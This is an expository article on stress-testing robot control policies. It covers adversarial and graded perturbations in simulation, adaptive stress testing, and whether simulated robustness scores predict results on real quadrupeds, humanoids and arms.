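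The robot's own stability also matters. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues made policies repeat each action for several steps, the quadruped was less affected than the pole or the walker, even though it has more joints to control. They attribute this to its natural stability and describe the humanoid as the least stable of the four. A ranking of which disturbances do most damage to a humanoid may therefore not apply to a four-legged robot.

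These policies were trained in the disturbed environments, so the table measures how hard the combination is to learn as well as how hard it is to withstand. A graded test with the same settings would give different results, and the losses could be larger because the policies would have had no chance to adapt.

### Gravity and blur in a vision-language-action policy

Chen and colleagues conclude that changes in a scene's appearance affect policies that rely on cameras more than physical changes do. In their test of π0.5 on battery insertion, the policy kept 0.95 of its nominal performance under the largest gravity change but only 0.33 under the strongest image blur.

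The comparison is less clear because Chen and colleagues scored how closely the robot's joint angles followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery ended up in the mouse. If the arms' controllers hold each joint close to its target angle, extra gravity barely changes that score, even if the arm drops the battery. A policy that inserted the battery by a different route would score lower despite succeeding.

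The levels do not correspond across factors either. The three dynamics factors have three levels each and the other factors have four, so the comparison pairs the third level of gravity with the fourth level of blur. The robot's logs provide realistic values for execution delay and command noise, but they do not record how often its cameras produce such a blurred image.

The image tests do have something like a common unit, because Chen and colleagues measured how much each disturbance changed the camera images. The strongest blur changed them by 13 per cent. A change in brightness altered them seven times as much but barely reduced the policy's performance, probably because brighter light leaves the edges of objects in place, while blur removes the fine detail the policy needs to align the battery with its slot. Disturbances that change the images by the same amount may therefore not be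 equally difficult, because this measure ignores which details the task requires.

In *RoboPRO*, an independent test of π0.5, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model for 80 simulated household tasks and counted how often it completed them. It succeeded in 70 per cent of episodes in clean scenes and 61 per cent in scenes cluttered with other objects. Under a stricter score, the robot must also avoid shifting another object by more than a centimetre, turning one by more than about six degrees, or pressing on furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons.

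Half of the training demonstrations took place in cluttered scenes with 6 to 15 obstacles, the same range as in the tests. The drop to 61 per cent therefore measures how much harder clutter makes the tasks for a policy already trained on it. Li and colleagues also test blur, but only at one mild strength, so their results can show whether blur matters but not how performance falls as blur increases.

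## Searching for the worst perturbation within fixed limits

Changing one parameter at a time misses combinations such as a slippery floor, a heavy torso and weak motors. A full grid covers them but quickly becomes too large. With five values for each of six parameters, it has 5⁶ = 15,625 environments, compared with 25 when only one parameter changes at a time. Running 20 episodes in each environment of the grid takes 312,500 episodes. Full-length Hopper episodes would add up to 29 days of simulated movement, and two more parameters would extend this to about two years.

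Testing only the 64 environments at the corners of the grid can miss the worst combination for a legged robot, because raising a parameter can make the task harder at some values and easier at others. In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (2024), researchers pushed a simulated two-legged robot with a force that reversed direction at a regular frequency, and reported no simple monotonic relation between the disturbance's parameters and the risk of falling. A moderate push in time with the robot's steps could plausibly do more harm than a stronger one out of time with them.

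A grid also holds each value constant during an episode. If a value could change at every step, five possible values over 1,000 steps would give 5¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, too many to test. An adversary can instead search for harmful perturbations within limits that the tester sets, such as a maximum force. The limit is then the perturbation level, and a graded test repeats the search at several limits.

### Forces with a budget

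Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, gave the adversary control of forces at chosen points on the robot's body. On Hopper it pushes the foot, and on HalfCheetah the torso and both feet. At each step, the policy μ issues a command a_t and the adversary ν applies a force f_t. The policy receives the reward r_t and the adversary receives −r_t, so the training goal is

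max over μ of [ min over ν of the mean of Σ r(s_t, a_t, f_t) ], with every force no larger than F

The budget is F, and F = 0 gives ordinary training. The method, RARL, trains the two in turn:

1. Start both with random parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes and improve the policy.
3. Hold the policy fixed, run new episodes and improve the adversary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for 500 rounds on Hopper.

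The adversary has to keep learning, or the policy could adapt to one fixed pattern of forces. On a balancing task, the adversary learned to push an already tilted pole further over. On Hopper, it pushed horizontally against the robot's movement in the air, then counteracted gravity and reduced friction while the foot was on the ground.

An upward force can reduce friction only as far as the force limit allows. Under the 3-newton limit in RRLS, pulling up on the foot of a standing 15-kilogram Hopper reduces the available friction by only 2 per cent. An adversary this weak cannot imitate a floor with a tenth of the normal friction, which may partly explain why RARL did poorly on the RRLS grid. Pinto and colleagues found that their own RARL policies handled changed mass and friction better than a standard baseline did, so protection against forces sometimes carries over to changed physics.

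### Taking over or altering commands

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the policy's commands instead. If the policy chooses a and the adversary chooses ā, the two versions are

takeover: execute ā with probability α, otherwise a

mixing: execute (1 − α)·a + α·ā

In both mixing and takeover, the policy maximises its return against the adversary that lowers that return most, and α limits the adversary's influence. Suppose α is 0.1, the policy commands 0.8 and the adversary commands −1. Mixing produces 0.62 at every step. Takeover also averages 0.62, but it leaves the policy's command unchanged on about nine steps in ten and runs the motor at full reverse on the rest. Tessler and colleagues compare takeover to a sudden push and mixing to a constant force, such as the effect of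 a robot being heavier than expected.

A policy without randomness can be optimal under takeover, because the adversary's most harmful command does not depend on what the policy would have done at that step. Under mixing, the most harmful command can depend on the policy's choice, so a predictable policy may be easier to counter, and the optimal policy may have to choose some commands at random.

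*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) notes that takeover is closely related to uncertainty sets based on total variation distance. An adversary that takes over with probability α can change the probability of any set of next states by at most α. A total variation set of that size therefore includes every change the adversary can cause, and also changes that no motor command could cause, such as a sudden shift of the whole body in mid-air.

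The training loop resembles RARL's, with one adversary update after every N policy updates. Tessler and colleagues tried N from 2 to 20 and α from 0.01 to 0.2 on Hopper, with five seeds per setting, then removed the adversary and tested the policies on body masses not used in training. Takeover worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while mixing showed no clear pattern. They then used α = 0.1 on other robots. Both versions outperformed the standard algorithm in most tasks, even without perturbations, but takeover did worse than standard training at balancing a pole. One explanation they offer is that the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn the task.

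Budgets are not always directly comparable between papers, because the mixture formula varies. Zouitine and colleagues reverse the original weights, writing α·a + (1 − α)·ā, so α = 0.1 gives the adversary a 90 per cent share in their formula and a 10 per cent share in the original.

### Once per episode or at every step

An adversary that sets the physics once per episode tests how well a policy tolerates fixed conditions, for example by finding the combination of leg mass and floor friction that causes the most trouble. This suits a robot with an unknown load or a slightly miscalibrated motor. An adversary that acts at every step tests how the policy handles events during a run, such as gusts, uneven ground or a motor that cuts out briefly.

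Choosing the wrong type of adversary can overstate or understate the danger. A leg's mass stays constant during a stride, so an adversary that changes it at every time step would overstate the danger of an unknown load. A constant sideways force would understate the danger of gusty wind. If both adversaries have the same range, the one that acts at every time step can always hold its value constant, so its true worst case is at least as bad as the other's. The difference between the two worst cases shows how much of the damage depends on timing.

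The test also depends on what the adversary can observe. In the dynamic model that Zouitine and colleagues describe, the adversary observes the current state and the policy's action before it responds. Wind, however, does not react to a robot's posture. To model such disturbances, a tester can make the adversary choose the whole sequence of forces before the episode begins, or limit how quickly the force may change.

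### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail, rather than the most damaging perturbation within a budget. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes it, a search algorithm chooses disturbances, and the simulator returns the likelihood of each one and whether a failure has occurred. The search needs no access to the simulator's internal workings. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) states the goal as maximising the probability of a sequence of events that ends in failure. With x_t as the disturbance at step t, and independent disturbances, this means

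maximise Σ log p(x_t | s_t), subject to the run ending in failure

Most searches penalize runs that do not fail instead of requiring failure. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) also describes an optional term that ranks these runs, for example by how close they came to a collision.

Because of the logarithm, many small disturbances lower the score less than one large disturbance that adds up to the same push. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, one of size 0.1 lowers the score by 0.5 compared with no disturbance, and one of size 0.3 lowers it by 4.5. Nine disturbances of 0.1 in the same direction lower the score as much as one of 0.3 but add up to three times the push.

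*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) compared two algorithms that search for failures in simulated vehicles. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences, and it found them more efficiently. A tester who had used only tree search would have overestimated the vehicle's safety.

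The preference for likely disturbances can also mislead the search. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn that an algorithm may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never reach a failure. They simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing the road. Go-explore, an algorithm for tasks in which rewards give little guidance, found failures without using the distance between car and pedestrian as a hint. Other reinforcement learning methods found none in the same scenarios.

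*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X and found several categories of near mid-air collision. The researchers reported these to the developers, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. However, the likelihood of the worst sequence found can be far lower than the overall failure rate. A thousand other sequences that also end in failure, each a tenth as likely, would together be a hundred times as likely.

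### Random and adversarial perturbations of equal size

A simple calculation shows why adversarial perturbations usually do more harm. Suppose there are n separate disturbances, each between −ε and ε, and each lowers the return by g points per unit in the harmful direction. An adversary pushes them all in that direction and causes a loss of n·g·ε. Uniform random disturbances have an average effect of zero and a typical effect of g·ε·√(n/3). The ratio is

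n·g·ε / (g·ε·√(n/3)) = √(3n)

For three motors over 100 steps, n is 300 and the ratio is 30. Feedback and the unequal effects of the disturbances change this ratio on a real robot, but the advantage comes from coordinating the disturbances without making them larger.

*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared attacks with random noise on a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. With a perturbation limit of 0.1, the paper's optimised attack reduced forward speed by 24.4 per cent, the next-best attack by 19.6 per cent, and random noise by no more than 1.4 per cent. The attacks appear to alter the state readings that the policy receives, so these results do not directly apply to changes in friction or motor strength.

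*Keep on Going* (2025) trained humanoid policies with domain randomization, then trained an attack policy limited to the same types and maximum sizes of perturbation. The attack still succeeded against the randomized policies, so random training within a range does not guarantee protection against the worst sequence in that range. Training against the attack improved robustness more than domain randomization did. The attack acted only in states where the humanoid policy was vulnerable. According to the paper, this avoided the excessive caution that constant attacks produce.

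Perturbations with the same limits can differ in average size. Gu and colleagues had a large language model choose disturbances between 0.2 and 0.8 to the observations of a PPO policy on Ant. These lowered performance more than uniform random values from the same range. But uniform values average 0.5, while the language model could choose values near 0.8 every time. A better control would shuffle the chosen disturbances in time, which preserves their sizes but removes their coordination with the robot's movement.

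A graded test can also vary the adversary's budget. *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied gradient-based attacks of increasing size to several policies. The return on Walker2D fell steadily from about 2,000 to 500 as attack size rose to 1.0, then stayed there. The return on HalfCheetah was still about 1,500 at a size of 2.0. Walker2D's return may have stopped falling because no attack could push it lower, or because these particular attacks stopped becoming more effective.

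### When the worst case is implausible

Critics of worst-case testing can object that real disturbances are not chosen to do the most harm. If a random disturbance has an even chance of pushing in the harmful direction at each step, it will do so for 100 consecutive steps about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A policy designed to withstand such sequences may be slower without ever needing the protection.

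*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an attack can also make a task unsolvable even for an optimal policy that has adapted to it, which leaves nothing to learn from. The paper uses the example of a robot facing a dangerous bridge. Strong attacks near the bridge can teach the policy to avoid it if there is another route, but if the bridge is the only way across, the attacks must stay weak enough for the robot to recover. A single fixed strength may therefore be too weak in one place and too destructive in another.

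The tester can partly answer this objection by basing the maximum force on measurements, restricting how often the adversary acts and checking that some other policy can still solve the task. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) instead changes the adversary's objective to a ratio of cost to disturbance. If a 2-newton force raises the cost by 100 points and a 6-newton force raises it by 120, a simple ratio favours the smaller force, at 50 points per newton against 20. This change is meant to prevent a known problem in RARL, where the adversary can learn faster than the policy and become too aggressive.

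Likelihoods can help show how plausible a perturbation is, but only if the probability model is realistic. Suppose a tester assumes independent command noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A constant offset of 0.05 for 1,000 steps lowers the log-likelihood of one motor's errors by 125, so the search practically rules it out, even though a badly calibrated motor produces that error continuously. The model therefore needs a separate probability for lasting offsets.

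A sequence of perturbations can reveal a common weakness even if that exact sequence is improbable. To check, the tester can shift its timing by a few steps, vary its size and run the policy again. If most of the altered sequences still cause a fall, the failure does not depend on exact timing or size and deserves attention. If nearly all of them are harmless, random disturbances will probably not trigger the failure.

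### Weak adversaries

The worst return an adversary finds is only an upper bound on the policy's true worst-case return, so a policy can look robust because the search was poor. This also makes policies hard to compare. If the best attacks found reduce policy A to 900 points and policy B to 1,500, B may be more robust, or the attack settings may work better against A.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests six robust training methods against 432 learned attackers, each trained with different settings. Attackers that worked well against one method often failed against others. Earlier studies used fewer attackers, such as 30, 50 or 216, and often did not report which settings they had tried. The paper recommends tuning the attackers separately for each training method.

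The same paper reports CVaR over the attackers, because the single worst result can be too cautious a measure for less critical uses. At 5 per cent, CVaR averages the results for about the 22 worst of the 432 attackers. However, adding hundreds of ineffective attackers would raise the CVaR without making the policy any safer, whereas the worst result would stay the same.

The most direct check is to train a new adversary against the frozen policy, as Pinto and colleagues did after training RARL and a standard baseline. RARL policies performed better under the new attacks, though they had the advantage of having trained against similar forces. Because the policy no longer changes, the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed environment. A thorough check has five steps:

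1. Freeze the policy and set the adversary's budget.
2. Train several new adversaries from different random starting points, with the policy's negative reward as their reward.
3. Vary their learning settings, and continue until more training no longer lowers the policy's return.
4. Select the most damaging adversary and measure its effect again in new episodes.
5. Compare it with random disturbances and simple rules under the same budget. If either does more damage, the search has failed.

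A policy's score against the adversary from its own training cannot replace this check, because the policy has already adapted to that opponent.

Retraining attackers takes a lot of compute because each policy needs its own. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the computation by first testing candidate policies against 40 attackers of one type and discarding those that do badly. It then tests the remaining policies against the full set of attackers and reports the one that performs best under attack. Choosing the best of several results makes the reported score somewhat optimistic. A final test against newly trained attackers would correct this.

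## Whether simulated stress tests predict behaviour on real robots

Engineers run graded tests in simulation hoping that policies that tolerate larger simulated changes will also do better on real robots. The most direct way to check this would be to test the same policies under increasing perturbations in simulation and then on hardware. Such experiments are scarce. Most of the published evidence shows only that a policy trained in simulation works on a real robot, that a simulator ranks policies in roughly the right order under normal physics, or that a real robot can carry a certain load.

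### Transfer after training in simulation

In an early demonstration in 2017, researchers trained policies for a robot arm to push an object to a target, using only simulations with randomized dynamics. The policies did about as well on the real arm as in simulation and tolerated significant calibration errors. This made a good case for randomized training, but it does not show that a stress test could have predicted which policies would succeed.

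Transfer can also succeed without randomization. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a physical version of the simulated Ant and trained 2,304 policies for it in simulation with fixed physics. They picked ten policies with simulated speeds spread evenly between 13 and 23 centimetres per second and ran each on the robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction.

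In *KlaskTron* (2026), which describes a robotic version of a tabletop game, the accuracy of the motor model mattered more. Policies failed immediately on the hardware when the real motors responded to commands differently from the simulated ones. Training with a learned model of the motors solved the problem, even without domain randomization.

Researchers often call such transfer "zero-shot", which usually means they did not fine-tune the policy on the target robot. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that they may still have used real data to fit the simulator or to choose between saved versions of a policy. In the second case, part of the success comes from hardware testing.

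### Rankings of the same policies in simulation and on hardware

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, came close to checking this directly. They trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid in two runs and took versions saved after the reward had levelled off. Thirteen of these stepped in place on the real robot. Another five walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees, which Khor and Weng simulated by applying forces of up to 20 newtons to the ankles and feet.

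The table shows how well each simulated score predicted the hardware ranking, measured by Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The performance reward combines posture, joint movement and staying upright, while the stability reward counts only the torso's tilt and rotation.

| Hardware test | Reward | Simulated score | Rank correlation |
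|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping in place, 13 policies | Performance | No disturbance | Below 0.25 |
| | Performance | Forces from a trained adversary | Below 0.25 |
| | Performance | No disturbance, worst-case estimate | Up to 0.55 |
| Uneven ground, 5 policies | Performance | Forces on ankles and feet | 1.0 |
| | Stability | Forces on ankles and feet | −0.3 |
| | Stability | No disturbance | −0.3 |
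| | Stability | Forces, worst-case estimate | Up to 0.9 |

The adversarial test predicted the hardware ranking slightly less well than the undisturbed simulation did. Khor and Weng therefore dispute the common assumption that a policy that withstands an adversary will also do well in milder real conditions. On uneven ground, the same simulated test predicted the ranking of the five policies perfectly under one reward and poorly under the other, so how well a simulator predicts rankings depends on how the policies are scored as well as on the physics.

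These samples are small. If two rankings are unrelated, their correlation across 13 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.29, so values below 0.25 are compatible with no relation or a moderate one. For five policies the standard deviation is 0.5, so a correlation of −0.3 could easily be chance. Two rankings of five policies would match perfectly by chance only once in 120 attempts.

The policies were also probably similar in quality, since they came from the late stages of two training runs. Suppose each policy's simulated and real scores both equal its underlying quality plus an independent error. If quality varies between policies with standard deviation σ_q and both errors have standard deviation σ_e, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the scores is

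σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

The correlation is 0.9 if the policies' quality varies three times as much as the errors, but only 0.2 if it varies half as much as the errors. So a test that can't rank similar policies may still separate good ones from bad ones.

Khor and Weng's worst-case estimate reweights the states that a policy visits in simulation to make its average reward as low as possible, with a limit k on the total reweighting. For small k, the result is

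mean reward − √k × standard deviation of the reward

With k = 0.25, the estimate is 0.85 for a policy with mean 1.00 and standard deviation 0.30, and 0.90 for one with mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.10. The estimate thus favours steady policies, which is plausible for a walking robot.

They also claim to prove that this estimate ranks policies at least as well as the plain simulated average, which cannot be true in general. If the simulator were exact, the first policy in the example would be better, but the estimate would still rank it second. The best results in the table also depend on k, and finding the best k requires the hardware results that the estimate is supposed to predict.

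Lupu and colleagues saw a similar change in the ranking of their ten Ant policies: the fastest in simulation came sixth on the robot. Some of this change may be due to chance or to the power and data cables, which the weaker policies got tangled in more often.

### High correlations in manipulation

Studies of robot arms often report much better agreement. *DREAM* (2026) compared three policies on each of two tasks, in simulations reconstructed from the real scene. The Pearson correlations between simulated and real success were 0.98 and 0.99, and the simulation ranked the policies correctly. The simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video model ranked eight policy variants accurately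 over 80 combinations of scene and instruction, but its predicted success rates were also too low.

With three policies, a high correlation is weak evidence. If the scores were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation of at least 0.98 in either direction would occur about 13 per cent of the time.

Combining tasks can raise the correlation further. Suppose two policies succeed in 90 and 85 per cent of simulated trials on an easy task, and in 20 and 15 per cent on a hard one. If they swap success rates on the real robot in both tasks, the correlation over all four pairs is still about 0.99, because one task is much easier than the other both in simulation and in reality. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 pairs of method and task because rank correlations from only four methods per task are unstable. It therefore also reports the mean maximum rank violation within each task. For each policy,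 this measure takes the largest real performance gap to any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these gaps. In the example it would be 5 percentage points.

Agreement between simulated and real results also depends on the simulator and the task. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tested a baseline built in the simulator IsaacLab and found a correlation of 0.65 for pushing a block but only 0.24 for routing a rope.

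These comparisons show that a good simulator can rank arm policies under ordinary conditions. None of them increases a physical perturbation step by step, so they don't show that a policy's score at 1.4 times nominal mass predicts its behaviour on a real robot.

### Two stress tests of the same humanoid

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods of training policies for TOCABI, a humanoid that weighs about 100 kilograms. The first used domain randomization, and the second added random forces at the joints and varied motor strength. The third, which the paper proposes, added torques from a small neural network, so the disturbance depended on the robot's current state. The network was redrawn for each episode.

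They then ran two kinds of stress test in simulation. One widened the randomized parameter ranges by 10 per cent. The other combined soft, rough ground with changed feet, which none of the policies had been trained on. Finally, the real robot walked on a gym mat 6 centimetres thick.

| Training method | Success within training ranges | Success in widened ranges | Simulated soft ground, three policies | Real gym mat |
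|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 94.1% | 89.5% | All fell within 6 s | All fell |
| Random forces | 82.3% | 77.9% | Two fell, at 12 s and 52 s | Some succeeded, others fell or veered off |
| State-dependent torques | 99.7% | 98.4% | None fell in 60 s | All succeeded |

Domain randomization ranked ahead of random forces in the test with widened ranges, but behind them on the mat. The soft-ground test predicted the mat results correctly. Both tests identified the best method and differed only in how they ranked the other two.

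Domain randomization had an advantage in the tests with widened ranges because its policies, unlike the others, had trained with varied mass, friction and damping. That training helped little on the mat. The comparison uses only a few training seeds per method, and the simulated soft ground resembles the mat closely enough that agreement between their results is not very surprising. Still, the comparison suggests that a stress test predicts better when it includes the physical effect that causes the real failure, even if other tests use larger perturbations.

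All three methods followed speed commands about equally well on ordinary laboratory floors, so hardware trials under normal conditions would not have revealed the difference either.

### Increasing loads on real robots

Payload is the easiest quantity to increase on a real robot, because a tester can add weights. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) describes testing a four-legged robot with added loads of 2.5, 3.8 and 5.9 kilograms, although training had covered only about 1.7 kilograms. At each load, the robot completed two series of rising speed commands, up to 2 metres per second, without falling.

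Six successes out of six are weak evidence of reliability, because a policy that failed 39 per cent of the time would still succeed six times out of six in about one set of trials in 20. The robot also did not fail at any level tested, so the tests set a lower bound on its tolerance but cannot show how its performance declines.

*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more trials, with ten per task. A Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, carried two and then three loose objects over four kinds of uneven terrain. The paper's method succeeded in 35 of 40 trials with two objects and 33 of 40 with three, a difference that chance could easily explain. Over all 80 trials, the method succeeded in 68 and the baseline in 54, which is much better evidence that the method's policy is more robust than the baseline's.

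For humanoids, the graded results and the hardware results can come from different tests. *TACT-ful* (2026) tests policies on simulated terrain with 15 and 20 kilograms at the pelvis, where its method's success rate falls from 50 to about 37 per cent. The real robot carries a 20-kilogram backpack only in a demonstration, and one successful walk can't show whether its success rate is closer to 37 per cent or 95 per cent.

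In *LOAD*, Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026) tested variants of a Go2 policy in simulation and on hardware, over beams of different widths and with different payloads. The policy infers the load from recent movement, with its parameters frozen. On hardware, the robot crossed a 10-centimetre beam with 6 kilograms on one side, and a 15-centimetre beam with 9 kilograms on one side or 11 kilograms spread evenly. Training had included at most 8 kilograms. The heaviest load carried is easy to understand, but it is less informative than success rates at each load would be.

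None of these hardware studies increases delay, push strength or friction step by step. The 273 settings in RobustRLlib are simulated, so they cannot show how real robots respond to such increases.

A tester could check this directly, without special equipment, by running 12 policies of clearly different quality with four payloads in simulation and on the robot, then comparing the two rankings at each payload. With 20 trials per policy and payload, this would take 960 hardware trials, or 32 hours at two minutes each, not counting repairs. The time and repairs required probably explain why such experiments are rare.

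### Effects missing from the simulator

Cha and colleagues show why a wide parameter range may still exclude reality. Any change of simulator parameters p can be written as an extra torque on the nominal robot:

M(q)·q̈ + c(q, q̇) + G(q) = τ + τ_p(s)

Here τ stands for the nominal motor and contact torques, and τ_p(s) is the effect of the changed parameters in state s. The simulator's formulas determine which functions τ_p are possible, so no parameter setting can reproduce the real mismatch if it is not one of them.

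If a simulated joint's only friction is the damping torque −b·θ̇, it has no friction at rest, whatever the value of b. A real gear may stick, resisting most strongly just as the joint starts to move, and a tester could vary b a hundredfold without testing that. Cha and colleagues also name effects such as hysteresis in the gears, where the torque depends on earlier movement. When they added an unmodelled spring to each simulated joint, the domain-randomized policies stopped walking, and walking speed under their own method fell from 0.83 to 0.36 metres per second.

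### Parameters that change together

Graded tests usually change one quantity at a time, but a payload changes mass, centre of mass and rotational inertia at once. Take a 15-kilogram robot, about the weight of a Go2, with 6 kilograms centred 10 centimetres to one side. The combined centre of mass moves sideways by

6 × 10 / (15 + 6) ≈ 2.9 centimetres

On a 10-centimetre beam, the edge is 5 centimetres from the middle, so the load shifts the robot's centre of mass more than halfway to the edge before the robot takes a step. Adding 6 kilograms to the simulated mass without moving its centre would not reproduce this shift. In training, Ren and colleagues account for it by stacking simulated objects in a basket and calculating all three quantities from the objects' positions.

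Other changes are linked over time. A heavier load makes the motors work harder and heat up, which may weaken them. If they do weaken, a short simulated test with extra mass and full motor strength would overestimate how well the robot would perform on a long walk. Lupu and colleagues mention that overheating is hard to model.

### Selection on the test itself

When the same perturbation grid is used to choose a policy and to score it, part of the policy's lead may come from unrealistic features of the simulator, and that part disappears on the robot. How much of the lead remains depends on the correlation r between simulated and real scores. If both are normally distributed, a policy z standard deviations above the average in simulation will on average be r·z above it on hardware. The best of 13 policies is typically 1.67 standard deviations above the average, so with a correlation of 0.25,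 its expected advantage on the robot is only 0.42 standard deviations. Reserving some perturbation levels for the final test removes the bias from the simulated score but doesn't make the simulator more realistic.

### Ruling out fragile policies

Defenders of simulated tests can argue that a test is useful if it identifies policies that are likely to fail, even if it doesn't predict exact success rates, because nobody then wastes hardware time or breaks a robot testing those policies. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) proposes estimating the probability that real success exceeds a chosen threshold, given the simulated result.

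Suppose 10 of 20 candidate policies would work on the real robot, and a simulated test passes 90 per cent of the working policies and 40 per cent of the others. It passes nine working policies and four that would fail, so the share of working policies rises from 50 per cent among all candidates to 69 per cent among those that pass. Only one of the seven rejected policies would have worked. The test is clearly useful, but passing it is far from a guarantee that a policy will work on the robot.

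This defence is reasonable, but it depends on the test's error rates. To measure how often the test rejects a good policy, testers have to run some rejected policies on the robot, which they have little reason to do. In the TOCABI experiments, a tester who had used the widened ranges to drop the weakest method would have wrongly rejected random forces and kept domain randomization, whose policies all fell on the mat.

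According to *Physical AI*, the survey of transfer methods, combining simulated and real trials can give a valid confidence interval for real performance, which simulated success rates alone cannot. This approach needs 20 to 25 per cent fewer hardware trials than testing only on the robot to produce an interval of similar width.
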